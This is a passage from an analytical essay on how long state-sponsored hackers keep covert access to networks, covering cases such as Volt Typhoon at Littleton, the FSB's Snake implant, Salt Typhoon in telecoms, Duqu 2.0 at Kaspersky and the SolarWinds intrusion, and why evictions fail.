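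The CISA report, published on 4 December 2025, described victims mainly in government and information technology. An update on 19 December added three samples, for a total of eleven, and two of the new ones were written in a different programming language from the rest. CISA's Nick Andersen went further than Google about the campaign's purpose. Beard (2025), in *CISA publishes malware analysis report detailing China-affiliated actors targeting government facilities*, quotes him as saying that such intruders embed themselves for long-term access, disruption and "potential sabotage".

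The intruders' access would have allowed sabotage. Ransomware gangs already disable many virtual machines at once by encrypting the storage of the server that runs them. But Google describes these intruders reading email and copying files, with no damage to the victims' systems. They were using their access actively instead of leaving it in place for later, so the campaign is better evidence about spies who maintain their access than about saboteurs who gain access and wait to use it.

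Another case, made public in June 2026, involved a failed eviction. The security company Volexity had started work on it in September 2025, when the intruders had been inside for at least eighteen months, according to The Hacker News (2026). After the victim cleaned its network, the intruders came back with stolen firewall credentials. They had also compromised a firewall at the victim's service provider. Cybersensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting* adds that one copy of BRICKSTORM was on a retired email archive server still connected to the network. After returning, the intruders installed GRIMBOLT and a simple third backdoor, which HEAL Security describes as a fallback in case BRICKSTORM stopped working.

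Volexity also found a weakness in how the intruders kept their victims apart. The control servers had different addresses but similar settings, so Volexity could search the whole internet for matching servers. In September 2025, within days of Volexity working out the search, every matching server went offline, probably because the intruders had noticed.

The known intrusions have similar dates. CISA's victim was compromised by April 2024, Volexity's by about March 2024, and the earliest known use of the Dell flaw was in the middle of that year. Investigators or the intruders themselves disrupted much of this access in or around September 2025. Stays of seventeen or eighteen months may therefore reflect the time between the start of a wave of break-ins and its exposure, more than any limit on how long a backdoor survives on an appliance. Without the investigations, some of these footholds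 might have lasted years longer. But the exposure also put many of them at risk in the same few weeks, despite the intruders' efforts to keep the discovery of one intrusion from affecting the others.

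## Volt Typhoon in American utilities

The BRICKSTORM intruders read email and copied files. Volt Typhoon, another hacking group that American officials attribute to the Chinese state, broke into water and power utilities, some of which had few secrets worth stealing. American officials think the group is getting into position to disrupt them during a conflict, most likely over Taiwan. If they are right, Volt Typhoon is a closer match than BRICKSTORM for a saboteur who gets in early and waits. China denies any involvement.

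Microsoft publicly disclosed Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of the group's activity to mid-2021, on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with American military bases. At the time of the disclosure, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

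Nine months later, in February 2024, the American government was more certain. CISA, the NSA and the FBI wrote in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* that they had high confidence Volt Typhoon was preparing to move from office networks to operational technology (OT) and disrupt it. The confirmed victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were small organisations with weak security that served larger ones or important places.

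### The five-year finding

CISA, NSA and FBI also reported "indications" that the group had kept access and footholds in some victims' IT environments for "at least five years". They did not say how many victims. The finding covers IT, meaning ordinary office computers and servers, not the systems that run pumps and switches.

Investigators first dated the start of the campaign to mid-2021. Five years before February 2024 is early 2019, so they had underestimated the campaign's age by more than two years.

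The group's access may not have been continuous for all five years. CISA, NSA and the FBI say it returns to the same organisations over several years to check and improve its access. At one victim, the intruders probably copied the database of accounts and passwords from three domain controllers over four years. At another, they copied it twice in nine months. The repeated copying suggests they expected some of the old passwords to stop working.

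An intruder who steals a password database can keep access for a long time. Suppose the intruder recovers the passwords to 20 accounts, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being changed within a year. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 20 are changed in that time is less than 0.1 per cent. To shut the intruder out completely, the owner has to reset all the passwords at once or close the remote connection through which the intruder uses them. Few owners do either unless they have noticed the intruder.

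Volt Typhoon evidently did not trust its access to last five years without checking, so the finding is weak evidence of how long access lasts when someone plants it and leaves it alone.

The five-year figure also does not measure how long the intruders could have reached operational technology (OT), and the agencies do not say that anyone kept that kind of access for five years. In one confirmed case, the intruders had moved into a control system and could have reached a second. In some others, they had passwords that would have worked on OT. CISA describes a water utility where, over nine months, they worked their way to a vCenter server next to the OT. That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, so the intruders may have been one step from the equipment.

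### The intrusion at Littleton

The best-documented victim is Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a utility that serves two towns northwest of Boston. According to its trade association, the American Public Power Association, the utility runs no power stations and is not part of the bulk electric system.

On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, the week before Thanksgiving, the utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call from someone who claimed to be from the FBI. The caller said the utility was one of about 200 critical-infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had broken into, and asked him to click on a link. Lawler thought it was a scam and rang the local FBI office to check. He still had doubts until federal agents turned up on Monday morning. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* names the assistant general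 manager, David Ketchen, as the person who took the call. In both accounts, the warning came from the FBI and not from the utility's own staff.

The FBI may have found the victims by following the intruders' connections. Volt Typhoon hid behind the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers, many too old to receive security updates. In *Silent Train* (2026), Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, describes how it tracked the botnet and worked with American agencies to notify victims. The team can see traffic that a small utility can't.

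Littleton was already installing OT sensors from Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial systems. The trade association says the sensors had been in place for a month or two before the call. They helped the utility confirm the intrusion and see where the intruders were going, though they did not raise the alarm. Dragos says, in a case study that is also sales material, that the discovery made the utility speed up the installation. The system may therefore not have been fully working when the FBI called.

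#### Checking the 300 days

SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports, citing Dragos, that the intruders had been in the network since February 2023, "for more than 300 days", when the utility learned of them just before Thanksgiving.

These dates give a dwell time of less than 300 days. Thanksgiving was on 23 November that year, which puts the call on 17 November. The dwell time was therefore 289 days if counted from 1 February, or 262 if counted from 28 February. To have stayed more than 300 days, the intruders would have had to arrive by 20 January.

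The figure of "more than 300 days" most likely includes time after the discovery. Federal investigators wanted to watch the intruders, and CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that Lawler let them. The trade association says this left the network exposed for about another month. If the access ended around 17 December, it lasted between 292 and 319 days. "More than 300 days" is therefore plausible as the total length of access but too long as a dwell time. The figure could also be a loose conversion of "10 months".

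#### What the intruders took and how they lost access

The intruders took operating procedures for the OT and data on the physical layout of the grid, which would help someone choose what to attack. They got no sensitive customer data, and Boston 25 News reports that the utility's operations were unaffected.

The intruders entered Littleton's network through a firewall. Lawler told Boston 25 News, in *Targeting American Utilities*, that the firewall had a zero-day vulnerability. But the trade association says a contractor had failed to install a patch, and MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, calls the flaw a year old. If so, it was probably no longer a zero-day when the intruders used it, and ordinary patching would have stopped them from getting in that way.

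The accounts also differ on why the intruders never took control of the equipment. MITRE credits segmentation, the division of a network into parts with barriers between them. But the trade association describes a flat network, where anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything. Dragos also lists mixed office and OT traffic among the utility's problems, and saw the intruders moving around close to the OT. These last two accounts draw on people who worked on the case, so segmentation probably did little to stop the intruders, who may not have wanted control yet.

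To remove the intruders, Littleton rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and isolated the important parts from one another. Rebuilding is drastic, but it doesn't require finding every foothold first. CISA's general advice to Volt Typhoon victims is to assume that the intruders have every password, disconnect the network from the internet and reset the credentials. Lawler says a utility of Littleton's size does not have the staff to build such a network alone. A year later, he knew of no harm to the utility or its customers.

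Littleton is one of roughly 200 victims, and CBS News found no other utility willing to talk. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the attackers' nine months in its network were typical.

### Why there is so little to find

Volt Typhoon lives off the land and rarely leaves behind a program that investigators can search for, as they could with BRICKSTORM. At Littleton, according to CBS News, the intruders installed no malware. They stole logins and posed as an employee. CISA says the usual technical traces, such as known malicious files, are generally lacking, so finding the intruders at one victim gives other victims little to search for.

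Defenders are left looking for unusual behaviour, but many organisations have no record of normal use to compare it with. The intruders study the staff, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. They also delete selected logs.

Volt Typhoon does leave some evidence. CISA points investigators to a Windows application log that can show someone copying the password database and often outlasts the security logs. Such records may have let the agencies trace thefts over four years. A wiped log is also suspicious, because administrators seldom wipe logs. But a small utility may have no one assigned to check them.

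Dwell time is harder still to establish in operational technology (OT) networks. Tonkin (2026) notes in the Dragos presentation *2026 Electric OT Threat Trends and Defensive Priorities* that when Volt Typhoon copies configuration files from an engineer's computer, it looks like troubleshooting. If nobody was recording the OT network at the time, investigators can't later reconstruct what happened, because the commands leave no lasting record. The evidence would look much the same whether an intruder had been there for a month or for four years.

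Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that only 46 per cent of the company's assessments found adequate monitoring of the OT network. In 56 per cent of its penetration tests, which are attacks carried out with the client's consent, testers misused the client's own tools without setting off an alert.

Dragos sells fixes for the problems it reports, so it benefits from bad results. But the results come from organisations that hired a specialist to examine them, and those that never did would probably have worse results. At Littleton, the supervising engineer was impressed just to see which machines were communicating.

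Lack of money is part of the problem. The trade association has used government-funded programmes to award 32 utilities a little over $14 million for OT security, or roughly $440,000 each. A utility in a town of 10,000 people would struggle to raise that much on its own.

### Short visits since late 2023

American authorities disrupted the KV botnet around the turn of 2024. The intruders lost their usual route to their victims but kept the passwords they had already stolen. They also had a replacement route, on which Black Lotus Labs first saw consistent activity in November 2023, the month of the call to Littleton. The lab published its findings in October 2026 under the name Silent Train.

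Silent Train is a series of short chains of hijacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers, internet-connected gadgets and some business equipment. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) explains that the intruders use each chain once, against one target, and then discard it. They often stay in the target's network for only a few hours or minutes, and erase their traces before they leave. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), Michael Horka, who led the research, says that the intruders could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours.

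An intruder who made one four-hour visit a month would be active for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5 per cent of the time. Defenders who searched the network on an ordinary day would find nobody, but the intruder would still have access as long as the stolen password worked. Horka has seen the group take documents on military operations and credentials that could provide long-term access. He thinks it is spying as well as pre-positioning, whereas in 2024 the agencies thought its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage.

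The group also breaks in again through new flaws. Black Lotus Labs links it to four confirmed zero-day campaigns and a probable fifth, mostly against products that manage many other machines. "Access for years" could therefore mean one unbroken period or several shorter ones. A group whose password stops working in March and who gets back in through a new flaw in June has been in the network on and off all year. The gap matters most to a saboteur, who might be ordered to act while locked out.

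Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims over three years, including energy and water organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities. Horka warns that his team's observations are incomplete. They do show that outsiders can still detect a group this careful if they can watch enough internet traffic, although they cannot tell from that traffic whether an old password still works.

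### Dragos on control systems and sites nobody will find

Dragos tracks a group it calls VOLTZITE, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon but may not match it exactly. Dragos (2026) reports that VOLTZITE got closer to industrial equipment during 2025. The group reached American pipeline operations by breaking into cellular gateways, which connect remote sites over the mobile network. It then moved to engineering workstations, the computers used to configure industrial controllers. There it copied configuration files and alarm data and investigated what conditions would make a process shut down.

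That is more serious than a foothold in an office network, because an intruder who knows what triggers a shutdown has done some of the long preparation that sabotage requires. But the activity Dragos describes took place in 2025, and it does not show that the group had had access to those workstations for years.

A second group, which Dragos calls SYLVANITE, now carries out some of the break-ins. Dragos says it overlaps with UNC5221, the group that Google first linked to BRICKSTORM. According to Tonkin, SYLVANITE exploited flaws in Ivanti's VPN products within 48 hours of their disclosure and passed its access at an American electric utility to VOLTZITE within days. With a steady supply of new access, VOLTZITE depends less on any one foothold surviving.

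Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters in February 2026 that Volt Typhoon was still getting into American infrastructure. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes him as saying that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries. He expects part of the infrastructure to remain compromised if current efforts don't change.

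Lee's claim about undiscovered sites is an inference from what Dragos has seen at the utilities it has examined and from how little monitoring the others have. The inference is reasonable, although his company sells such monitoring. But the intruders must have lost access to some of these sites through routine changes, unless they check every site often enough to restore it.

Lee says several of the largest electricity companies can already detect and remove the intruders, and that new regulations over the next three to five years will help others do so. He expects many water utilities never to reach that level. The difference is mostly money and staff, since the intruders use similar methods against both.

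This limits how far the five-year finding applies to a well-guarded network. CISA, NSA and the FBI do not identify the victims in which access lasted that long, so some may have been large companies with good security. But the intrusions they describe depended on unpatched firewalls, passwords that stayed valid and logs that nobody read, and an owner with enough staff can fix all of these. It is hard to say how much that would shorten an intruder's stay, because the large electricity companies that have removed Volt Typhoon have not published how long it was in their networks.

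## Snake and Salt Typhoon after their discovery

Littleton removed its intruders, but Volt Typhoon continued elsewhere. An operation like Volt Typhoon is a programme with staff, tools and a list of targets, and it can continue for many years after losing access to any one network. The programme's age is easily mistaken for the time the attackers spent inside a single network.

### APT1's seven years and its 356-day average

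Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a spying group that Mandiant believes to be Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant counted 141 victims and traced the break-ins back to 2006, so the programme was about seven years old when the report came out. The group kept its access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days. Its longest known stay was at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months.

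The average stay was thus about a seventh of the programme's age. APT1 had 141 victims over seven years, or about 20 a year, so if each stay lasted about a year, the group was inside roughly 20 of these networks at any one time. It could lose access to one every two or three weeks and still be inside about 20, as long as it broke into new ones at the same rate. That was evidently not hard, because it broke into at least 17 new victims in January 2011 alone.

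The average covers only 91 of the victims. For the other 50, either the group was still active or Mandiant could not tell when it had stopped. Leaving out unfinished stays probably makes the average too low, and so does lost evidence, as in Mandiant's yearly figures.

APT1 returned to these networks periodically rather than every day. In one case, someone came back once a week for four weeks to take the past week's email. The group also installed more backdoors as it spread. Mandiant usually found several kinds in any network where the group had spent more than a few weeks, and the intruders also logged in with stolen VPN passwords. After nearly five years, the machine they first got in through may have been long gone. The 1,764 days, like Volt Typhoon's five years, are therefore better evidence of how long access lasts when intruders keep renewing it than of how long an untouched backdoor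 survives.

### How Snake outlived its exposure

In the 2023 *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, FBI agent Forry asked a court for permission to disable Snake, an implant that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) had used for nearly twenty years. FSB officers began developing it in late 2003 and started using it around early 2004. They infected hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries, including NATO government computers.

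Most of the infected machines only passed data along. The FSB could send documents from a foreign ministry through an infected computer in the United States, so anyone checking the ministry's connections would see an American address instead of a Russian one. The FSB kept the number of infections low to reduce the risk of detection.

The American government investigated Snake and related tools for almost all of Snake's life, and security companies published descriptions of it. The FSB responded by rebuilding it. According to CISA's *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware* (2023), a joint advisory with allied agencies, the changes made Snake harder to detect both on a computer and in network traffic. The developers had built Snake from separable parts, so if they thought investigators had worked out one of its ways of communicating, they could replace that part and keep the rest.

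Baiardi and Sammartino have this kind of resupply in mind when they dispute that cyberweapons are short-lived. Snake supports their argument, but resupplying it took the FSB a team of developers working on one implant for two decades.

It is harder to say how long Snake lasted on any one machine. Forry writes that it stays on a computer indefinitely, and that the FBI watched some infected computers for years. The FBI found Snake at an organisation it calls Victim-A in about 2016, and in early 2022 Victim-A's infected computers were still in contact with others in the Snake network. Snake survived there for about six years after its discovery because Victim-A had agreed to let the FBI monitor the infection to find other victims.

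Victim-E is better evidence of a failed eviction. Around 2017 the FBI told this organisation that one of its computers was infected, and a scan confirmed an older version of Snake. Victim-E refused to let the FBI monitor its computers. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI saw Snake traffic there again. Forry does not say what Victim-E did in between. Snake may have survived a clean-up, the FSB may have broken in again, or Victim-E may have done very little.

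A third organisation, Victim-F, had closed down and thrown away the infected computer by the time the FBI contacted it in 2022, so the FSB had already lost its access there.

CISA and its partners also found that when an infected machine stopped responding, the FSB would infect it again within days. A record of Snake on one network in 2017 and again in 2021 may therefore include several separate infections. Reinfection suited spies because they lose little by missing a few days of documents. But the FSB had to check its infected machines constantly, at some risk of exposure.

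### Operation Medusa

The FBI got into the Snake network because its operators made mistakes. They had used an encryption key that was too short to be secure, and in some rushed installations they left the programmers' notes in the software. Snake's web traffic also contained a counter that increased predictably, so the FBI could recognise an infected computer after seeing two or three messages.

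The network's structure also helped investigators. Each implant carried a list of other infected computers to send its data to, typically four and at most ten, so one infected machine led investigators to others. The FBI traced a connection from Victim-A to Victim-B in 2018, and from Victim-B to Victim-C in January 2020. The BRICKSTORM intruders at least partly avoided this weakness by giving each victim its own control domain.

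The FBI then wrote a program called PERSEUS, which imitated Snake's operators. It could contact a suspected computer, confirm the infection and send commands that made Snake overwrite vital parts of itself. Between March and May 2023, the FBI confirmed Snake on eight computers in the United States. It planned to disable Snake on those computers on about 8 May, while foreign governments acted against infections elsewhere. Quartz, citing a senior FBI official, reports that the network was running until the day before the operation.

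Snake had by then been in use for about nineteen years. The FBI's operation ended it on those computers but did not necessarily end the FSB's access to them. The Justice Department warned that the FBI had not fixed the flaws that let the intruders in, or looked for any other tools they might have left behind. Snake usually came with a program that recorded what people typed, including passwords. Forry describes how the FSB could use those passwords to get back into a cleaned computer and restore Snake, so a victim who did nothing more after May 2023 was still at risk.

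### Salt Typhoon's entry and longest stays

Salt Typhoon is a spying group that American officials attribute to China. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that it broke into at least nine large American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

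American officials began investigating Salt Typhoon in late spring 2024, and the break-ins became public that autumn. Officials have since moved the start of the campaign back. The August 2025 joint advisory dates it to 2021 or earlier (Doyle, 2025). Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, said the group had been active since at least 2019, according to Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present in critical networks*. The campaign was therefore at least three to five years old when the American investigation began.

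We can't tell from either date when the group entered a particular American phone company. The longest documented stay is more than three years, in a network that Cisco's Talos research team described in February 2025 without naming its owner.

Salt Typhoon's stay in one state's Army National Guard network has firmer dates. Defense One (2025) reports, from a Department of Homeland Security memo, that the group "extensively compromised" the network between March and December 2024. The memo draws on a Defense Department investigation, and a transparency group obtained it through a freedom-of-information request, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Salt Typhoon’ hackers infiltrated National Guard, had 9 months of access*. Nine months is short compared with Snake's stays, but the intruders were still in the network about half a year after officials began investigating the group's phone company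 intrusions, and several weeks after that campaign was in the news.

The intruders chose equipment in the phone networks that made long stays easier. According to CISA, they took over large backbone routers, which carry traffic for many customers and are often hard for their owners to monitor. They changed the routers' settings and firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, to keep their access and avoid detection.

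CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports that Michael Machtinger, an FBI intelligence official, said in February 2026 that the intruders had mostly got in through basic weaknesses rather than zero-days. If a network's owner removes the intruders but leaves those weaknesses in place, they could get in the same way again.

Some of these weaknesses were known in advance. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That seems too strong, because the campaign was at least a year old by then and the group may already have been inside some of the companies. A former official also told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report,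 in an old signalling system called SS7, only for some early reconnaissance and not to break in.

### Conflicting accounts of whether the intruders are out

By December 2024, AT&T said it had no activity by state hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the incident, according to Total Telecom. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that early that month, officials told reporters they still did not know the full scope of the intrusions.

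Leatherman later told CyberScoop that the hackers were "largely contained" and "dormant" in the phone networks. The Verge Today's *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information* repeats those remarks. Dormant intruders still have access, so the description is less reassuring than it sounds.

In August 2025, American agencies and more than a dozen foreign partners published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (CISA, 2025), which urges network owners to hunt for the intruders. It covers a wider set of activity that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The NSA linked this activity to three Chinese companies that supply China's intelligence service and army. CISA called the activity ongoing, and some of the evidence was only two months old. Leatherman said it had targeted more than 600 organisations in 80 countries.

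Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in December 2025 that he was getting conflicting information from different parts of the government. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025) quotes him: "I believe they're still inside." Some assessments he had received found no recent evidence of the hackers taking information, which could mean either that the companies had evicted them or that they were still inside and waiting.

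Mandiant assessed the security of AT&T and Verizon after the break-ins, and its assessments might help settle whether the hackers are still in the networks, but both companies refused to give them to Senator Maria Cantwell. She asked for a hearing with their chief executives in February 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. The refusal leaves outsiders with only the companies' word, though it is not evidence that the hackers are still there, since a company has other reasons to keep a list of its weaknesses private.

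Two weeks after Cantwell's letter, Machtinger said of Salt Typhoon and Chinese intelligence in general that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing". The remark does not show that the group is inside any particular company. He also said the companies that worked with the FBI and CISA early on had been the most successful in limiting the damage.

In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had a different kind of access, through equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States, despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Internet traffic crosses many networks, so this alone does not show that the firm helped the hackers.

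As of late November 2026, no company or agency appears to have published proof that the intruders are gone from all nine companies, and what would count as proof is unclear. A company can show that it removed the footholds it found and has seen no sign of the intruders since, but they chose the routers because owners can see so little of what happens there.

### Why evictions fail

A network owner can only remove the footholds it knows about. In December 2024 CISA and the FBI advised phone companies to keep an inventory of all their devices, keep logs and change default passwords. Such basic advice suggests that some companies were not already doing this. CyberScoop describes the sector's networks as a patchwork created by years of consolidation. A company that has absorbed others may own routers that its security staff don't know about and that an intruder could find first.

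The list of footholds can also grow during the investigation, as it did in the BRICKSTORM campaign. In an NSA release that NE Herald reprinted, the agencies that issued the August 2025 advisory recommend identifying everything the intruders can access before taking any action the intruders would notice.

T-Mobile did the opposite, and it apparently worked. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, told Bloomberg that in late 2024 its engineers noticed unauthorised users running commands on network devices (interview carried by Insurance Journal, 2024). The company had been looking for suspicious activity for months. Simon and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). OODA Loop dates this to a night in November 2024.

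T-Mobile says the intruders never got beyond the network devices to customers' calls or messages. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the company has not published enough detail to verify this. If the company is right, immediate action worked because the intruders had not had time to spread. The same response would achieve much less against a group that had been inside for three years and had a dozen other ways back in.

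T-Mobile's intruders came in through another provider's connection by impersonating a trusted router. Phone companies have to connect to one another, so a company that has removed intruders from all its own devices may still have a trusted connection to a network where they remain.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because cleaning the network they were taken from does not stop them from working on others. From the one National Guard network, Salt Typhoon collected network diagrams and administrators' credentials for the Guard's networks in every other state and at least four territories. At least 53 other networks therefore had to change their passwords. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of changing all of its stolen passwords in time, the probability that all 53 did so would be about 7 per cent.

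SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* reports that Salt Typhoon took configuration files from several government and infrastructure organisations early in 2024, and that someone later used at least one of them to exploit a flaw in another agency's network. Stolen configuration files can stay useful to an attacker for longer than stolen passwords, because an owner can change a password in a minute but the layout of a network may stay the same for years.

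Some equipment is also too important to switch off. The surest way to clean a router with altered firmware is to take it out of service and replace it, or at least reload all its software from a trusted copy. The owner of a backbone router has to move its traffic elsewhere first, and the settings copied to the new machine may include the intruder's changes. The work is expensive, and Cantwell cites reports that phone companies have taken few protective measures because of the cost. Littleton could rebuild its network from scratch because it serves only two towns. A national phone company would have to rebuild in stages, with each clean part connected to parts where the intruders might still be.

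## Intrusions into security companies and other well-defended organisations

The phone companies struggled to see what was happening on their own routers. Other victims of state hackers employ people to hunt for intruders, and a few sell that service to others. Intrusions into their networks are the closest public evidence of how long covert access can last when a network's owner expects intruders.

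Five such intrusions have been described publicly in some detail. The victims were Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company; FireEye, the American security company that then owned Mandiant; Microsoft; MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that maintains a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques; and F5, which makes devices that manage and protect internet traffic. The intruders reached FireEye through the software maker SolarWinds.

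### Duqu 2.0 at Kaspersky

In early 2015, a test of Kaspersky's prototype product for detecting state hackers revealed signs of an attack on the company's own network. Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015) attributes the malware, Duqu 2.0, to the group behind a spying tool from 2011. Kaspersky believes a government sponsored the attack but does not say which one.

According to Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015), the attack on the company began in 2014 with an employee in one of its smaller Asia-Pacific offices. Kaspersky suspects a phishing email, but the intruders had wiped a mailbox and browsing history to hide how they got in. They probably used a zero-day, because the infected machines had all the available patches.

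Kaspersky gives no entry date, but its technical report contains some clues. The intruders appear to have gained administrator rights through a flaw that Microsoft patched in November 2014. If they used it while it was still a zero-day, they were inside by then, and the dwell time was at least about four months. One component dates from July 2014. If the intruders arrived with it that month, the dwell time was about eight months. In *Kaspersky Lab's Own Network Hit by Cyber-Attack* (2015), eWeek reports only that the attack went undetected for months.

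Duqu 2.0 ran in a computer's memory and left almost nothing on the disk, which made it hard to find but meant that a restart removed it. The intruders kept access to the network despite restarts by using a domain controller to reinfect the other computers regularly and by putting drivers on a few servers with direct internet connections. Even if every infected computer restarted at once, they could log back in through those servers with stolen passwords.

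The malware also contained code that made Kaspersky's antivirus program treat it as trusted. The intruders had evidently studied the products on sale, but they could hardly have tested their malware against a prototype that only Kaspersky had. Few organisations have a detection tool that attackers cannot buy and test against. The intruders may have been aware of the risk from unreleased tools, since Kaspersky's unreleased products against state hackers were among the things they were looking for.

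Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* calls the attack on the company a huge bet that the intruders lost, because a security company is almost certain to expose an attack on itself. But the intruders had months to read about Kaspersky's technology and current investigations, and Kaspersky could not undo that. The exposure probably did more damage to their other operations. They had varied the encryption and file names between attacks so that finding one victim would not lead to the rest, but Kaspersky still found other victims, including venues for the nuclear talks with Iran.

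### Nearly two years inside SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many companies and government departments use to monitor their networks. Intruders hid a backdoor, SUNBURST, in Orion's updates, and customers installed it themselves. Reaching victims through a supplier is called a supply-chain attack. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* (2021), by the American government's auditors, GAO, attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

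The attackers' time inside SolarWinds, the time since the tainted update and their time inside FireEye are all different, though people often give a single length for this intrusion.

The intruders spent longest inside SolarWinds. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. The company learned of the attack from outside on 12 December 2020, so the dwell time appeared to be about fifteen months. By May 2021 investigators had found older traces. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the intruders had access to email and software development systems for at least nine months before October 2019. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, also dates their early reconnaissance to January 2019 in Channel Futures' *SolarWinds Hack*.

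The dwell time was therefore at least 23 months. Four months of investigation had added eight months to the estimate, and the real figure may be higher because SolarWinds does not know when or how the intruders got in. It has ruled out a known, unpatched flaw. The remaining possibilities are that the intruders exploited a zero-day in another company's product, guessed a password or tricked an employee.

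In October 2019 the intruders modified Orion to test whether they could insert code into it. From 20 February 2020 they inserted the backdoor. They altered the program while SolarWinds' servers were building it and left the stored source code unchanged, so a programmer rereading the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the result, as it did with every update.

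At least thirteen months passed between the intruders' arrival and the attack on customers, which fits the months to years of preparation that Salmond and colleagues expect. An intruder who could stay inside SolarWinds for only six months might never have reached the trial.

The intruders removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, six months before anyone there knew about it. It is unclear how long they kept other ways in, but in May 2021 the company believed they were no longer active on its network. If they arrived in January 2019, their access lasted between about 17 and 28 months.

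### From the tainted update to a second phone

On 13 December 2020, FireEye published its analysis of a tainted Orion update in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. SolarWinds had signed the update on 24 March, 264 days earlier. No customer could have had the SUNBURST backdoor on its network for much more than nine months before FireEye's publication, however poor its defences, because the backdoor was not available earlier.

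Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through it.

FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate that the SolarWinds attackers had been in the company's network for "several months", according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. If they got in through the SolarWinds update, they had been there for at most about eight months when FireEye first noticed them in late November 2020.

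The attackers in FireEye's network were rarely active. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* quotes Mandia as saying that they were on the systems for three hours one day, and that a week would pass before they came back for a couple more hours. At three hours a week, they would have been active less than 2 per cent of the time.

FireEye found the intrusion by investigating an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone. Staff logging in from outside needed a password and a code from their phone, and the second phone had been registered to receive those codes. FireEye told a congressional committee that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, so the alert would have been easy to ignore.

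To get past the extra login code, the intruders had to register a new phone on an employee's account. This left a record that someone could question, and the employee could confirm or deny that the phone was theirs. At Littleton, by contrast, Volt Typhoon could pose as an employee for months with only a stolen login.

More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. On 8 December the company announced that intruders had stolen some of its most valuable tools (GBH, *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack*, 2020). Five days later it said they had got in through Orion's updates. The operation had taken almost two years, and it became public about three weeks after the alert.

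### Why the discovery affected every victim

Every customer with the SUNBURST backdoor had received it in the same few Orion updates, and every copy looked for instructions under the same internet domain. Once FireEye published patterns for recognising the backdoor, any Orion customer could search for it. According to Krebs (2020), the government told people to turn Orion off.

When SUNBURST contacted the domain, the address it looked up contained an encoded form of the victim's network name. The intruders probably used this name to choose their targets, but anyone with records of the lookups could also use it to work out which organisations were affected. Certain replies from the domain made the backdoor shut down permanently, so anyone who took control of the domain could disable it at every victim.

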